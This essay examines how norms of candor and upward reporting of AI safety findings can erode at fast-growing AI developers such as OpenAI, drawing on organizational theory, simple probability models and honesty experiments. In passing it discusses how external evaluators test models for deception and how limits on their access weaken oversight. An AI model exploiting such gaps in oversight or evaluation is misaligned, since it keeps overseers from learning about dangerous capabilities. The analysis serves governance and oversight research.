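# How norms of candor degrade inside fast-growing AI companies

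## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and rivals such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as models. Before a company releases a new model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The executives who decide on the release rarely run tests themselves, so they depend on what the testers tell them. So do the directors, regulators and outside researchers who watch over the executives.

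One explanation of how norms of candor can break down is that small deceptions by a company's leaders, if others tolerate them, spread and grow until staff stop passing on bad news about safety.

Candor means telling people what they need to know to make their decisions, including unwelcome news. A manager who tells the board that a model passed its tests, without mentioning that two of them never ran, has said nothing false but has not been candid. A norm of candor is a shared expectation that members of a group will be candid. A written policy does not create this norm; staff learn it by seeing what happens to colleagues who bring bad news and to those who mislead.

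Safety information covers the test results, incidents, doubts and objections that bear on whether an AI system is safe to train, use or release. Training is included because a model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing certain advanced training runs. Upward reporting means passing safety information from those who find it to managers, executives, the board and outside overseers. Researchers use the term organizational silence when many staff withhold concerns because they expect speaking up to be useless or to harm them.

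### The path of an unwelcome test result

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for abilities that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, describes how bad news should travel inside the company. Some weeks before a launch, for example, a researcher might find signs that a model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. The framework labels that level of ability "Critical" and requires OpenAI to halt the model's further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which could hurt the company far more than a missed launch date.

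The researcher first has to decide whether the finding is real or an artifact of the test. OpenAI sets warning levels for its automated tests in advance, and the results go into a Capabilities Report along with any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to read them. An observation is easier to leave out than a score, because somebody has to judge it noteworthy. OpenAI's framework has no step for the researcher's team lead, but in most organizations the lead would see a draft before anyone senior does, and could ask for another run, suggest milder wording or pass it on unchanged.

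The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper study. A second document covers how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. After reviewing both, the group recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions, but it cannot veto anything. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so the people assessing the risks depend on the leadership they advise for reappointment.

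That person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. The directors can use that power only if they know there is something to review.

Any OpenAI employee can bypass this ladder by raising a concern about a breach of the framework under a separate policy. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, so a researcher could check whether a finding was lost on the way up. But OpenAI limits access to highly sensitive information, which is likely to include the most alarming results.

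Regulators are further removed, and judge whether OpenAI has followed the law largely from what the company sends them. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European rules, test results go into a model report. Incidents are handled separately, and an employee's alert is one of several ways to detect them. The company then decides whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and whether the law requires a report.

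The last reader may be an outside evaluator, a separate organization that examines a developer's models, records or claims. Until recently such evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a closer arrangement with four organizations. One is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior in models. Transluce will reach its own conclusions, but OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally,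 though the safety committee of OpenAI's board receives the full text. If Transluce examined the imaginary model, the directors would read about it, but the public would not until OpenAI released the model.

### The five links

The claim about deception needs five things to happen in turn.

1. A leader deceives someone about something small, for instance by telling a customer that a feature is finished when it is not.
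2. Nobody corrects it. Those who know let it pass, and the leader pays no price.
3. Colleagues copy the behavior, or the same leader moves on to larger deceptions.
4. Staff start to filter what they report. They delay a finding, soften it or leave it out.
5. Decision-makers act without the safety information, and approve something they would otherwise have stopped or changed.

The third step resembles what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier ones caused no disaster. Unlike her idea, the claim about deception requires someone to lie.

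A chain of this length can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If the first deception had an 80 percent chance of occurring, and each later step had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen about one time in three. Strong evidence for one step does not establish the others. A chief executive may well mislead investors while engineers remain as blunt as ever in reporting faults to their managers.

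It is also unclear whether the deception causes the silence. The silence may come first, since a leader whose staff never object finds it easier to distort the truth. Or another factor, such as a deadline that everyone fears missing, may cause both.

### What fast growth changes

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, when its board removed and then reinstated chief executive Sam Altman. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed but could not immediately verify. Most of the new staff were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* also noted. Between November 2023 and March 2026, the company's headcount doubled about every eleven months. Even if nobody had left, more than four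 in five of its March 2026 employees had arrived after November 2023.

This matters because newcomers learn a norm by watching their colleagues. In a company whose staff grows 10% a year, every recruit has plenty of veterans to watch. At OpenAI's pace, a recruit may take cues from someone who arrived a few months earlier. A leader's early conduct, good or bad, could then shape how thousands of people behave, because they have seen nothing else there. Fast hiring could also dilute a bad norm if enough recruits bring better habits from their previous employers.

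Formal procedures also arrive late. OpenAI adopted the first version of its framework and set up the Safety Advisory Group on 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. The group is central to today's reporting path, but it did not exist when the company had 770 people.

### Rival explanations

Growth can also cut off safety information without anyone lying. Specialization and secrecy probably matter more than extra layers of management, which are usually blamed but increase slowly with headcount. If every manager had ten direct reports, a company of 770 would need three layers below the chief executive and a company of 4,500 would need four. People in a large company know less about what other teams are doing, and some of the barriers between teams exist for legitimate reasons. In *An update on independent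 evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because malicious actors could use some of it and some is commercially sensitive. The same reasons can justify keeping information from colleagues.

Reorganizations are hard to interpret from outside for a similar reason. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to the technology news site TNW, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that dividing such work by subject could leave no team with the whole picture, or could put the analysis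 closer to the engineers who can act on it. Either outcome is possible even if the company's leaders are honest.

Money is another possible explanation. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards. Someone with that much at stake has a reason to keep quiet about anything that might delay a product while a competitor releases its own, even if the chief executive is honest. But the average doesn't show how the awards are distributed, and wealth can also make people freer to speak, because they can afford to leave.

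Or the reporting may work, and outsiders may mistake disagreement for suppression. OpenAI's rules let the chief executive hear a warning and overrule it. An employee who is overruled may feel silenced even though the chief executive heard the warning. In some cases, unwelcome news did change what OpenAI did. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how OpenAI suspended access to a model after limited internal use on long tasks exposed failures that its tests had missed. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to receive the "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards. These cases count against any claim that safety information never gets through. They provide little evidence of how often it fails to, because OpenAI chose to publish them and nobody can publish a warning that a researcher never passed on.

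The explanations predict different patterns. If deception is the cause, people should go quiet after a deception is tolerated, and those who deal with the leader involved should be the quietest. If growth is the cause, silence should rise with headcount and reorganizations, and routine news should get lost about as often as unwelcome news. If pay is the cause, the people with the most unsold shares should be the quietest, and they should speak more freely once they have sold. If reporting works, the decision papers should contain the warning and a reason for going ahead.

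### Which evidence can test which link

| Link | Evidence that can test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A leader deceives in something small | Messages and minutes from the time; sworn testimony | Proof that a statement was false is not proof that the speaker knew it |
| Nobody corrects it | Board records; the leader's later pay and standing | A private reprimand may leave no record |
| Others copy it, or it grows | Laboratory experiments; fraud investigations | Experiments use small stakes; investigators study companies that have already failed |
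| Staff filter what they report | Anonymous surveys; early drafts set against final reports; interviews | People who fear speaking may also avoid the interviewer |
| Decision-makers act without the information | Accident inquiries that compare what each level knew on a given date | Hindsight makes a faint warning look clear |

Filtering by staff is the hardest of these to observe, since a report that nobody writes leaves no trace. Evaluators who work inside a company could help, because they can ask employees what was never written down. A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Under OpenAI's current terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking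 to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Security and confidentiality may well explain the rules, but under them an employee who keeps quiet for fear of the company could come forward only with the company's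 knowledge.

Developers differ in how much access they give outside evaluators. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends going further, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Without such access, much of what outsiders know about silence inside AI companies comes from people who have left or fallen out with them, and these people may differ from the colleagues who stayed.

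## Theories of how deception spreads and why staff fall silent

None of the main theories of dishonesty and silence in organizations covers all five links. Some management scholars explain how dishonest practices take hold and grow, while others study why honest employees keep quiet. Economists have built models in which subordinates distort their reports, or whole groups ignore bad news, even though each person responds sensibly to their own incentives.

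### How a dishonest act becomes routine

Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, describe three processes that together make corruption seem normal. Institutionalization turns a first corrupt act into a routine. Rationalization supplies excuses that let people take part without thinking of themselves as corrupt. Newcomers learn to do the same through socialization.

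In the earlier example, a manager's report to the board left out that two tests never ran. The next manager copies the format of that report, which has no line for missing tests, and from then on nobody has to decide to hide anything. Staff who notice the gap may tell themselves that it was the manager's decision (denial of responsibility), that no harm came of it (denial of injury), or that the company must release the model before a less careful rival does (appeal to higher loyalties). *Normalization of toxicity in organizations* (Mergen, Özbilgin and Tekeste, 2026) lists these three types of excuse from Ashforth and Anand's theory.

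A recruit may join in a deception because she earns a bonus when the model ships. Or her supervisor may ask her to shorten a caveat one month and delete one the next. Once she has signed an incomplete report, she will find it hard to object to another without explaining why she signed the first. "In most instances, the behavior creeps up on people," Anand says in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*.

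According to Ashforth and Anand, leaders can spread corruption without taking part in it if they condone or ignore it. When leaders tolerate a deception, everyone watching learns what the organization accepts. Mergen and colleagues object that the theory lists conditions that favor corruption, such as competitive pressure and organizational complexity, without explaining how they set off the theory's three processes. Every large AI developer is complex and under competitive pressure, so the theory is little help in predicting which of them will go wrong. It also explains little about a researcher who finds a bad result and has no part in hiding it.

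Jenkins and Delbridge extended the theory from corruption to lying by studying a company that had depended on deception since its founding and whose employees accepted it as part of the job. An organization can therefore become thoroughly deceptive without progressing from small lies to large ones.

### How one lie leads to bigger ones

Fleming and Zyglidopoulos (2006), in *The Escalation of Deception in Organizations*, the working paper behind their 2008 article, explain why one undetected lie tends to lead to others. They attribute the first lie to familiar causes, such as greed, a looming deadline or expectations the company cannot meet. For example, a manager whose firm is losing money might report better results than it achieved. The false figures hide the losses for a while but don't reduce them. When the next report is due, the manager still has the original reason to lie, and telling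 the truth would now expose the earlier lie. The manager also finds it easier to excuse lying the second time.

The lies then get bigger. The manager has to invent explanations that protect the earlier figures, and the losses keep growing because nobody can discuss them openly. Fleming and Zyglidopoulos also draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people facing losses take gambles they would otherwise refuse. Eventually the manager can no longer sustain the growing deception alone and has to persuade, order or threaten others to help.

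Deception spreads more easily in complex organizations. When many specialists each handle a small part of a deception, no single part looks alarming, and other departments may repeat false figures in good faith. Once lying is widespread, the people who run internal checks have reason not to look closely, and new employees come under pressure to go along.

This theory requires the lie to stay undetected, so it doesn't fit well with the claim about tolerated deception, in which colleagues or directors know about the lie and let it pass. A leader whose board already knows the truth has less need to lie to the board again to cover up the first lie. The remaining explanation is that people learn lying carries no penalty.

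The escalation also depends on the hidden problem getting worse, and at a fast-growing company it may well get better. If a chief executive tells a customer in March that an unfinished feature is done, the engineers may have finished it by April, leaving nothing to hide. If Fleming and Zyglidopoulos are right, exaggerations should grow mainly where the gap between claim and reality widens. That could happen if a company promised a level of safety that became harder to deliver with each more capable model.

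Fleming and Zyglidopoulos use examples such as Enron and WorldCom, which became famous because the deception had grown enormous. Companies where someone lied once and then stopped rarely attract a book or an investigation. Fleming and Zyglidopoulos acknowledge that escalation is not inevitable, and that researchers usually arrive midway or after the collapse, when they may see only what the theory leads them to expect. The two also concentrate on active lies about money, because outsiders struggle to tell deliberate silence from ignorance. Failures to pass on safety information will often be silences of this kind.

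They raise one possibility that runs against the fourth link. As exposure approaches, less involved employees may come forward, so a deception that spreads to more people also creates more potential whistleblowers.

### Why honest staff keep quiet

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) trace employees' silence to managers who fear criticism, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to lie. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the theory, explains that managers often feel threatened by negative feedback, especially from subordinates. They avoid it, dismiss it or attack the credibility of whoever brings it. Many also believe that employees look after themselves first, that top management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy.

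Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves and seldom ask for criticism. Employees notice and discuss it with each other. If someone objects to a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may blame the objection, although none of them knows the real reason. As the story spreads, staff can come to believe that speaking up is more dangerous or more useless than it is. Meanwhile, executives hear no complaints and assume everyone agrees.

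Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. They also interviewed MBA students who had jobs, and 85 percent of the students had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. That figure includes people who had felt this way only once, and MBA students are not typical employees. Still, if silence is this common in ordinary companies, finding it at an AI developer is weak evidence that the leaders there are deceptive.

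Morrison and Milliken's theory does not clearly predict that fast growth makes silence worse. They expect shared beliefs about the danger of speaking up to form more readily in a stable workforce, and a company that doubles its staff in a year has few settled groups of colleagues. But they also expect silence to be worse in tall hierarchies and where people must coordinate closely, and growth can bring both.

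### Reporting what the boss already thinks

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) uses a mathematical model to show that a firm can create yes-men just by paying people according to a superior's judgment. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on the model, sets out its assumptions. A boss wants to estimate something, such as the chance that an AI model will help a user carry out a cyberattack. An employee can investigate, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate becomes. The boss has a rougher estimate. Nobody will ever learn the true figure, so the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close the two estimates are.

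Paying an employee for agreeing with her boss rewards effort, because careful work brings her estimate closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to the boss's. It also rewards finding out what the boss thinks. If her tests point to 30 percent and she has heard that the boss expects 10, she earns the most by reporting a figure in between. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep employees honest. The urge to conform is also likely to make decision-making more centralized.

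*Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) restates the idea in terms of office politics. A subordinate who contradicts the boss risks looking incompetent and having to defend every step of the analysis, so even people of good character have reason to slant their reports.

The assumption that the truth never comes out holds for only some safety information. If a tester reports that a model broke into a particular system, a colleague can repeat the attempt. But if the tester reports a 2 percent chance of disaster and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether 2 percent was right. The pressure to agree with the boss should therefore be strongest in judgments about rare catastrophes.

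Overcoming Bias notes that real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain, although the model implies that a boss should hide any opinion until the employee has done the work. The post suggests that these bosses speak up because their own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. One reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable where he had worked, since engineers like to look smarter than their managers. That is only an anecdote, but many AI researchers come from a similar culture.

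Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, disputing the view that firms must choose between them. If companies can write such contracts in practice, yes-men are a sign of badly designed pay.

### Denial that spreads between colleagues

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models how people in a group deceive themselves. Everyone sees the same news about a joint project. Each person either accepts bad news or explains it away, and then decides whether to keep working. People enjoy hope and suffer from dread while they wait for the outcome, so denial brings some comfort, but it also leads them to waste effort on a failing project.

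Each person's eventual payoff is

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ is the value of the project, effort is either 0 or 1, and α is the weight of the person's own effort in the result. Suppose bad news means θ is −5, and α is one half. A person who stops expects to lose nothing if the others also accept the news and stop, but 2.5 if they carry on. When the others carry on, the truth is more painful to accept, so denial is more attractive. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

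Denial spreads in this way only if carrying on with a project does harm. If the project is still worth doing after bad news, colleagues' optimism makes the news easier to bear, so people become more willing to face it.

Under some conditions a group can settle into either realism or denial. Let p be the chance of good news, and let θ be H after good news and L after bad. Both outcomes are then possible, for people with a certain range of sensitivity to hope and dread, if

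(1 − p)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

With p at 0.9, H at 10 and L at −5, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 5(1 − α), so the condition holds if the others' effort has more than 30 percent of the weight in each person's payoff. Two companies with similar staff and the same bad news could then react in opposite ways.

Leaders have more influence than their staff over whether a company faces bad news or ignores it. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager ignores bad news, while the manager loses little if a worker ignores it, so in Bénabou's model subordinates tend to adopt the manager's attitude. An executive who sincerely but wrongly believes that an AI system is safe could therefore affect staff much as a liar would. Bénabou adds that can-do optimism may help a young company but endanger it once it has grown and taken on projects that can do serious damage.

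Some evidence from the 2008 financial crisis supports the idea that denial can be sincere. Bénabou cites research by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. Managers who privately expected a crash would have been unlikely to buy then.

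But Bénabou assumes that everyone sees the same news. At an AI developer, a tester may know something the chief executive does not. The model fits leaders who receive a warning and talk themselves out of it, but not the fifth link, where the warning never reaches them. It also gives a reason to protect dissenters in advance, since a group already in denial will not want to hear from them.

### Illustration: when speaking up seems worthwhile

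None of these theories explains in detail how a leader's lies would make an honest employee withhold a test result. A simple calculation with invented numbers can suggest how. Suppose that an employee reports a concern if

qB > rC

where q is the chance that the report changes the decision, B is the value of that change to the employee, r is the chance of retaliation and C is what retaliation would cost. With B at 100, r at 0.1 and C at 200, the expected cost of speaking is 20. If q is 0.3, the expected benefit is 30 and the employee speaks. If q is 0.15, the benefit is 15 and the employee keeps quiet.

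Suppose the employee's q is 0.3, and she then learns that the chief executive falsely told the board that a safety review had approved a model. If she now expects the chief executive to misstate half of all warnings before they reach the board, q falls to 0.15 and she stops reporting, although nobody has threatened her.

This works only if staff know about the deception and the person responsible for it stands between them and the decision-maker. A lie to an investor about revenue might not change q. Discovering a deception could also make an employee more eager to speak, because a board that hears falsehoods needs the truth more. If B doubled to 200, the employee would report even with q at 0.15.

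Pay in shares can keep people quiet even if they trust their leaders. Technology companies often grant shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in stages over several years, and those who lose their jobs usually forfeit whatever has not vested. Suppose dismissal would cost the employee unvested shares worth 150, on top of the original 200. C rises to 350 and the expected cost of speaking rises to 35, so she keeps quiet at q = 0.3.

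Fast growth raises C further. If the company's value doubles, the same unvested shares are worth 300, C reaches 500, and the employee speaks only if q is above 0.5, even though the contract and the chance of retaliation haven't changed. A competitor that offered to replace the lost shares would bring C back down, and sought-after researchers may well receive such offers.

Employees who own shares can lose money when their warning succeeds. With the original numbers, if a successful report would delay a product and cut the value of the employee's shares by 40, the expected benefit at q = 0.3 drops from 30 to 18, which is less than the expected cost of 20. This applies to vested shares too, while the employee owns them. But if the unsafe product could ruin the company, employees who own shares have a strong reason to stop it.

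In Bénabou's model, people whose fortunes depend more on the group are also more likely to deny bad news altogether. He notes that employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns, who presumably knew how to spread their risks, still held 30 percent of its stock on its last day. Unlike someone who stays silent to protect unvested shares, an employee who has come to believe nothing is wrong would have no warning to give even after the shares vest.

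### Illustration: bad news passing through four handoffs

Even if a researcher decides to speak, other people have to pass the message on. OpenAI's path from researcher to team lead, Safety Advisory Group, chief executive and board has four handoffs. If each handoff succeeds with probability 0.9, the message reaches the board about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If the probability is 0.7, it gets there about 24 percent of the time.

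Adding channels makes the news more likely to get through. If three independent channels each deliver it 24 percent of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.76³, or about 44 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 56 percent.

These figures assume that handoffs are independent and that each has the same probability of passing news on. The second assumption can hide a single person who blocks everything. If three people always pass bad news on and the fourth never does, the average is 0.75 and the formula gives 32 percent, but nothing arrives. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) models a chain of people who decide strategically how much to reveal. In the model, one pivotal person's place in the chain can determine whether the person at the top learns anything. The pivotal person may withhold information because of how they expect others in the chain to behave.

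Channels also stop being independent if the same fear affects everyone. Suppose a company is open half of the time, when each handoff succeeds with probability 0.95, and fearful the other half, when the probability is 0.45. The average is still 0.7. A single channel now delivers the news 43 percent of the time, because successful handoffs cluster. With three channels, the news gets through 56 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent if the channels were independent and of the same quality. During the fearful periods, it gets through only 12 percent of the time, even with three channels.

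A hotline run by managers whom staff already fear would therefore add little. Outside evaluators of OpenAI must involve the company before talking in depth to some employees, so outside evaluation also depends partly on the internal channel it is supposed to back up.

### Where the theories conflict

| Theory | Links it helps explain | Who has to be dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Ashforth and Anand | Nobody corrects a deception; others copy it | Someone, though leaders may only look away |
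| Fleming and Zyglidopoulos | A first lie; larger and more widespread lies | At least one person, at any level |
| Morrison and Milliken | Staff filter reports; executives decide without them | Nobody |
| Prendergast | Staff filter reports | No leader; staff shade what they report |
| Bénabou | Decision-makers fail to act on bad news | Nobody, though people deceive themselves |

The theories differ on what silent employees believe. In Morrison and Milliken's theory, employees know the truth but are afraid to say it. In Prendergast's, they also know it but adjust their reports for the sake of their pay. In Bénabou's model, they have stopped believing the bad news. Private messages could help distinguish these cases, since frightened employees may still confide in colleagues they trust. An anonymous reporting line could also help, because it would be useful to employees who are afraid but not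 to those who see nothing to report.

The theories also disagree about what would happen if an honest chief executive replaced a deceptive one. If the pay system stayed the same, Prendergast's model implies that staff would go on bending their reports toward the new boss's opinions. In the calculation with q, staff would start to speak once they believed the new boss passed warnings on. Morrison and Milliken recommend new top managers as one way to break a silence, but they expect employees who have lost trust to remain cynical for some time.

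## Experiments on growing dishonesty and withheld bad news

Psychologists and economists have tested parts of these theories by paying volunteers in ways that make lying profitable and watching what they do. The experimenter knows the truth, sees the first lie and randomly assigns volunteers to different temptations. Nobody investigating a real company can do that. But someone fabricated some of the best-known data in honesty research.

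### Whether small lies grow

In 2016 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and three colleagues, including the behavioral economist Dan Ariely, published an experiment on whether lying gets easier with repetition. Volunteers looked at pictures of glass jars filled with pennies and advised a partner, who secretly worked for the experimenters, on how much money each jar held. The volunteers believed their partner thought accurate advice would earn them both the most. But exaggerating sometimes earned the volunteer more at the partner's expense, sometimes benefited both, and sometimes benefited only the partner. The team estimated the size of each lie by comparing the advice with what the same person said about the same jar when accuracy paid best, so nobody had to admit to lying.

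Across 60 jars, volunteers exaggerated more and more as long as they gained from it. The average dishonesty of all 55 people correlated with the number of jars already seen at 0.66 when the partner lost out and 0.83 when both gained (1 would be a perfectly straight climb). When exaggerating cost the volunteer money and helped only the partner, it did not grow. Because averaging smooths out individual differences, these correlations don't show that most people's lies grew. In a second experiment with 25 people, lies grew when they helped only the liar, but not when they helped only the partner, even though those lies cost the liar nothing.

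People exaggerated by about £7 on average when they gained at their partner's expense and by about £13 when both gained. An executive who overstates progress to investors is often in a situation similar to the second, because colleagues who own shares gain too.

Brain scans of 25 volunteers suggested an explanation. As a volunteer told more self-serving lies, a region linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala, responded less to a lie of a given size. A sharper drop predicted a bigger increase in the next lie. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who took no part in the work, said in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that researchers needed to repeat the brain results in a larger sample.

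The growth in lying may also depend on how people are paid. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty tended to decline over time, although the trend was only descriptive. The paper suggests this may be because its volunteers earned money for all correct trials, while Sharot's team paid for one trial chosen at random. People who are rewarded repeatedly may get used to the reward as well as to the lying.

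Nobody in Sharot's experiment caught the liars or appeared to notice the lies. The experiment therefore fits Fleming and Zyglidopoulos's theory of undetected lies better than the claim that lies grow because others tolerate them.

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, came closer to testing tolerance. In four studies that gave people several chances to misbehave, they found that gradually increasing indiscretions made later ones more likely. They attribute this to moral disengagement, or persuading oneself that the usual standards don't apply. Big Think quotes researchers, apparently from the same team, as saying that half of the volunteers cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60 percent cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. In a comparison group that had no way to cheat in the first two rounds, they said, only about 30 percent cheated in the last.

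An early chance to cheat therefore doubled the rate of cheating later. But the people who had that chance also learned that they could get away with it, while the comparison group may have assumed that someone was checking. A company's staff could learn the same lesson when a leader misleads the board and keeps the job, and they could then become more dishonest even if their consciences hadn't weakened.

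The slide is also fairly easy to interrupt. In one of the team's experiments, thinking about risks and bad outcomes just before a chance to cheat prevented cheating, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* found that making excuses after misconduct led to more misconduct mainly among people whose self-image depends less on being moral. Two of its studies used hypothetical scenarios, though a third measured actual behavior.

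### Large bribes without small ones

Nils Köbis and colleagues at VU Amsterdam found the opposite pattern in 2017. Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes the first of their four experiments, in which 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding for a public project over five rounds. Some could first invite the official in charge to a banquet and later take them on a private vacation, while others could offer the vacation right away.

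The banquet secured an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds and the vacation in all of them, according to Jewish Business News. The total cost was the same either way. Students were much more likely to commit severe bribery when they could do it at once than when they had to start small. Köbis's team found that neither the size of the payoffs nor the students' judgments of the acts explained the difference.

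The team wondered whether people give in to a rare chance to get the whole benefit in a single act, which the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up* calls a golden opportunity. The design may also have contributed, because students on the gradual path had to make two corrupt decisions and could stop at either one.

Both sets of results could be right. Welsh's volunteers cheated on routine tasks for small sums, and cheating of that kind easily becomes a habit. Köbis's students faced a bribe whose nature and reward were both obvious. At an AI developer, describing test results optimistically in every monthly update would resemble Welsh's tasks, and hiding one failed test the week before a major launch would resemble Köbis's bribe. If Köbis is right about such decisions, a leader with no record of small deceptions could still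 hide the failed test, and a board that watches for small lies would get no warning.

### Overlooking a gradual decline

The second part of the claim is about people who see a deception and let it pass. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested whether observers accept misconduct more readily if it worsens slowly. Volunteers saw jars holding about $10 in pennies and had to approve or reject an estimate of each jar's contents. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

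For half of the volunteers, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the other half, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. From the eleventh round on, both groups judged the same estimates. Volunteers usually earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, but a computer checked one decision in ten and charged them $5 if they had approved an inflated estimate. Approving a $14 estimate earned them 56 cents, against an average penalty of 50 cents, so they had little to gain from being lax.

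| Study | Participants | What approvers earned money for | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentive | 73 | Approving | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentive | 75 | Taking part (fixed fee) | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

The second study also paid volunteers to estimate some jars accurately themselves. Those who had watched the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23. Some in the first group had apparently come to believe that the jars held more. An observer who believes this has lost track of what an honest estimate would be, which differs from noticing a deception and tolerating it.

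The results are now weak evidence, although they look consistent. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers, Max Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. He also took part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them.

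The paper also reports 200 observations for a test in the second study, although 74 people judging two estimates each would produce 148. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may be a slip. The difference between the groups would be statistically significant with either number.

### Fabricated data in research on honesty

In 2023 Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioral research, published evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino, a Harvard Business School professor, had co-written. The first post, *Clusterfake*, concerned a 2012 paper which claimed that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. The last, *Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (2023), by Uri, Joe and Leif, concerned a 2020 paper on professional networking. The bloggers said that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect the suspect data.

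Harvard had already investigated Gino. In their confidential *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023) concluded that she had committed research misconduct. Gino denied falsifying data and sued Harvard and the bloggers. A federal judge dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024, and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. Her 2009 paper with Bazerman is not one of the four.

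Ariely also co-wrote the 2012 paper on signing forms, which combined two laboratory experiments with a study of how many miles customers reported to a car insurer. The data for at least two of the three studies had been doctored, apparently by different people working separately, according to a City Journal review of Bazerman's book about the affair. Ariely supplied the insurance data but denied fabricating it, and no public finding has established who did. The journal retracted the paper in 2021.

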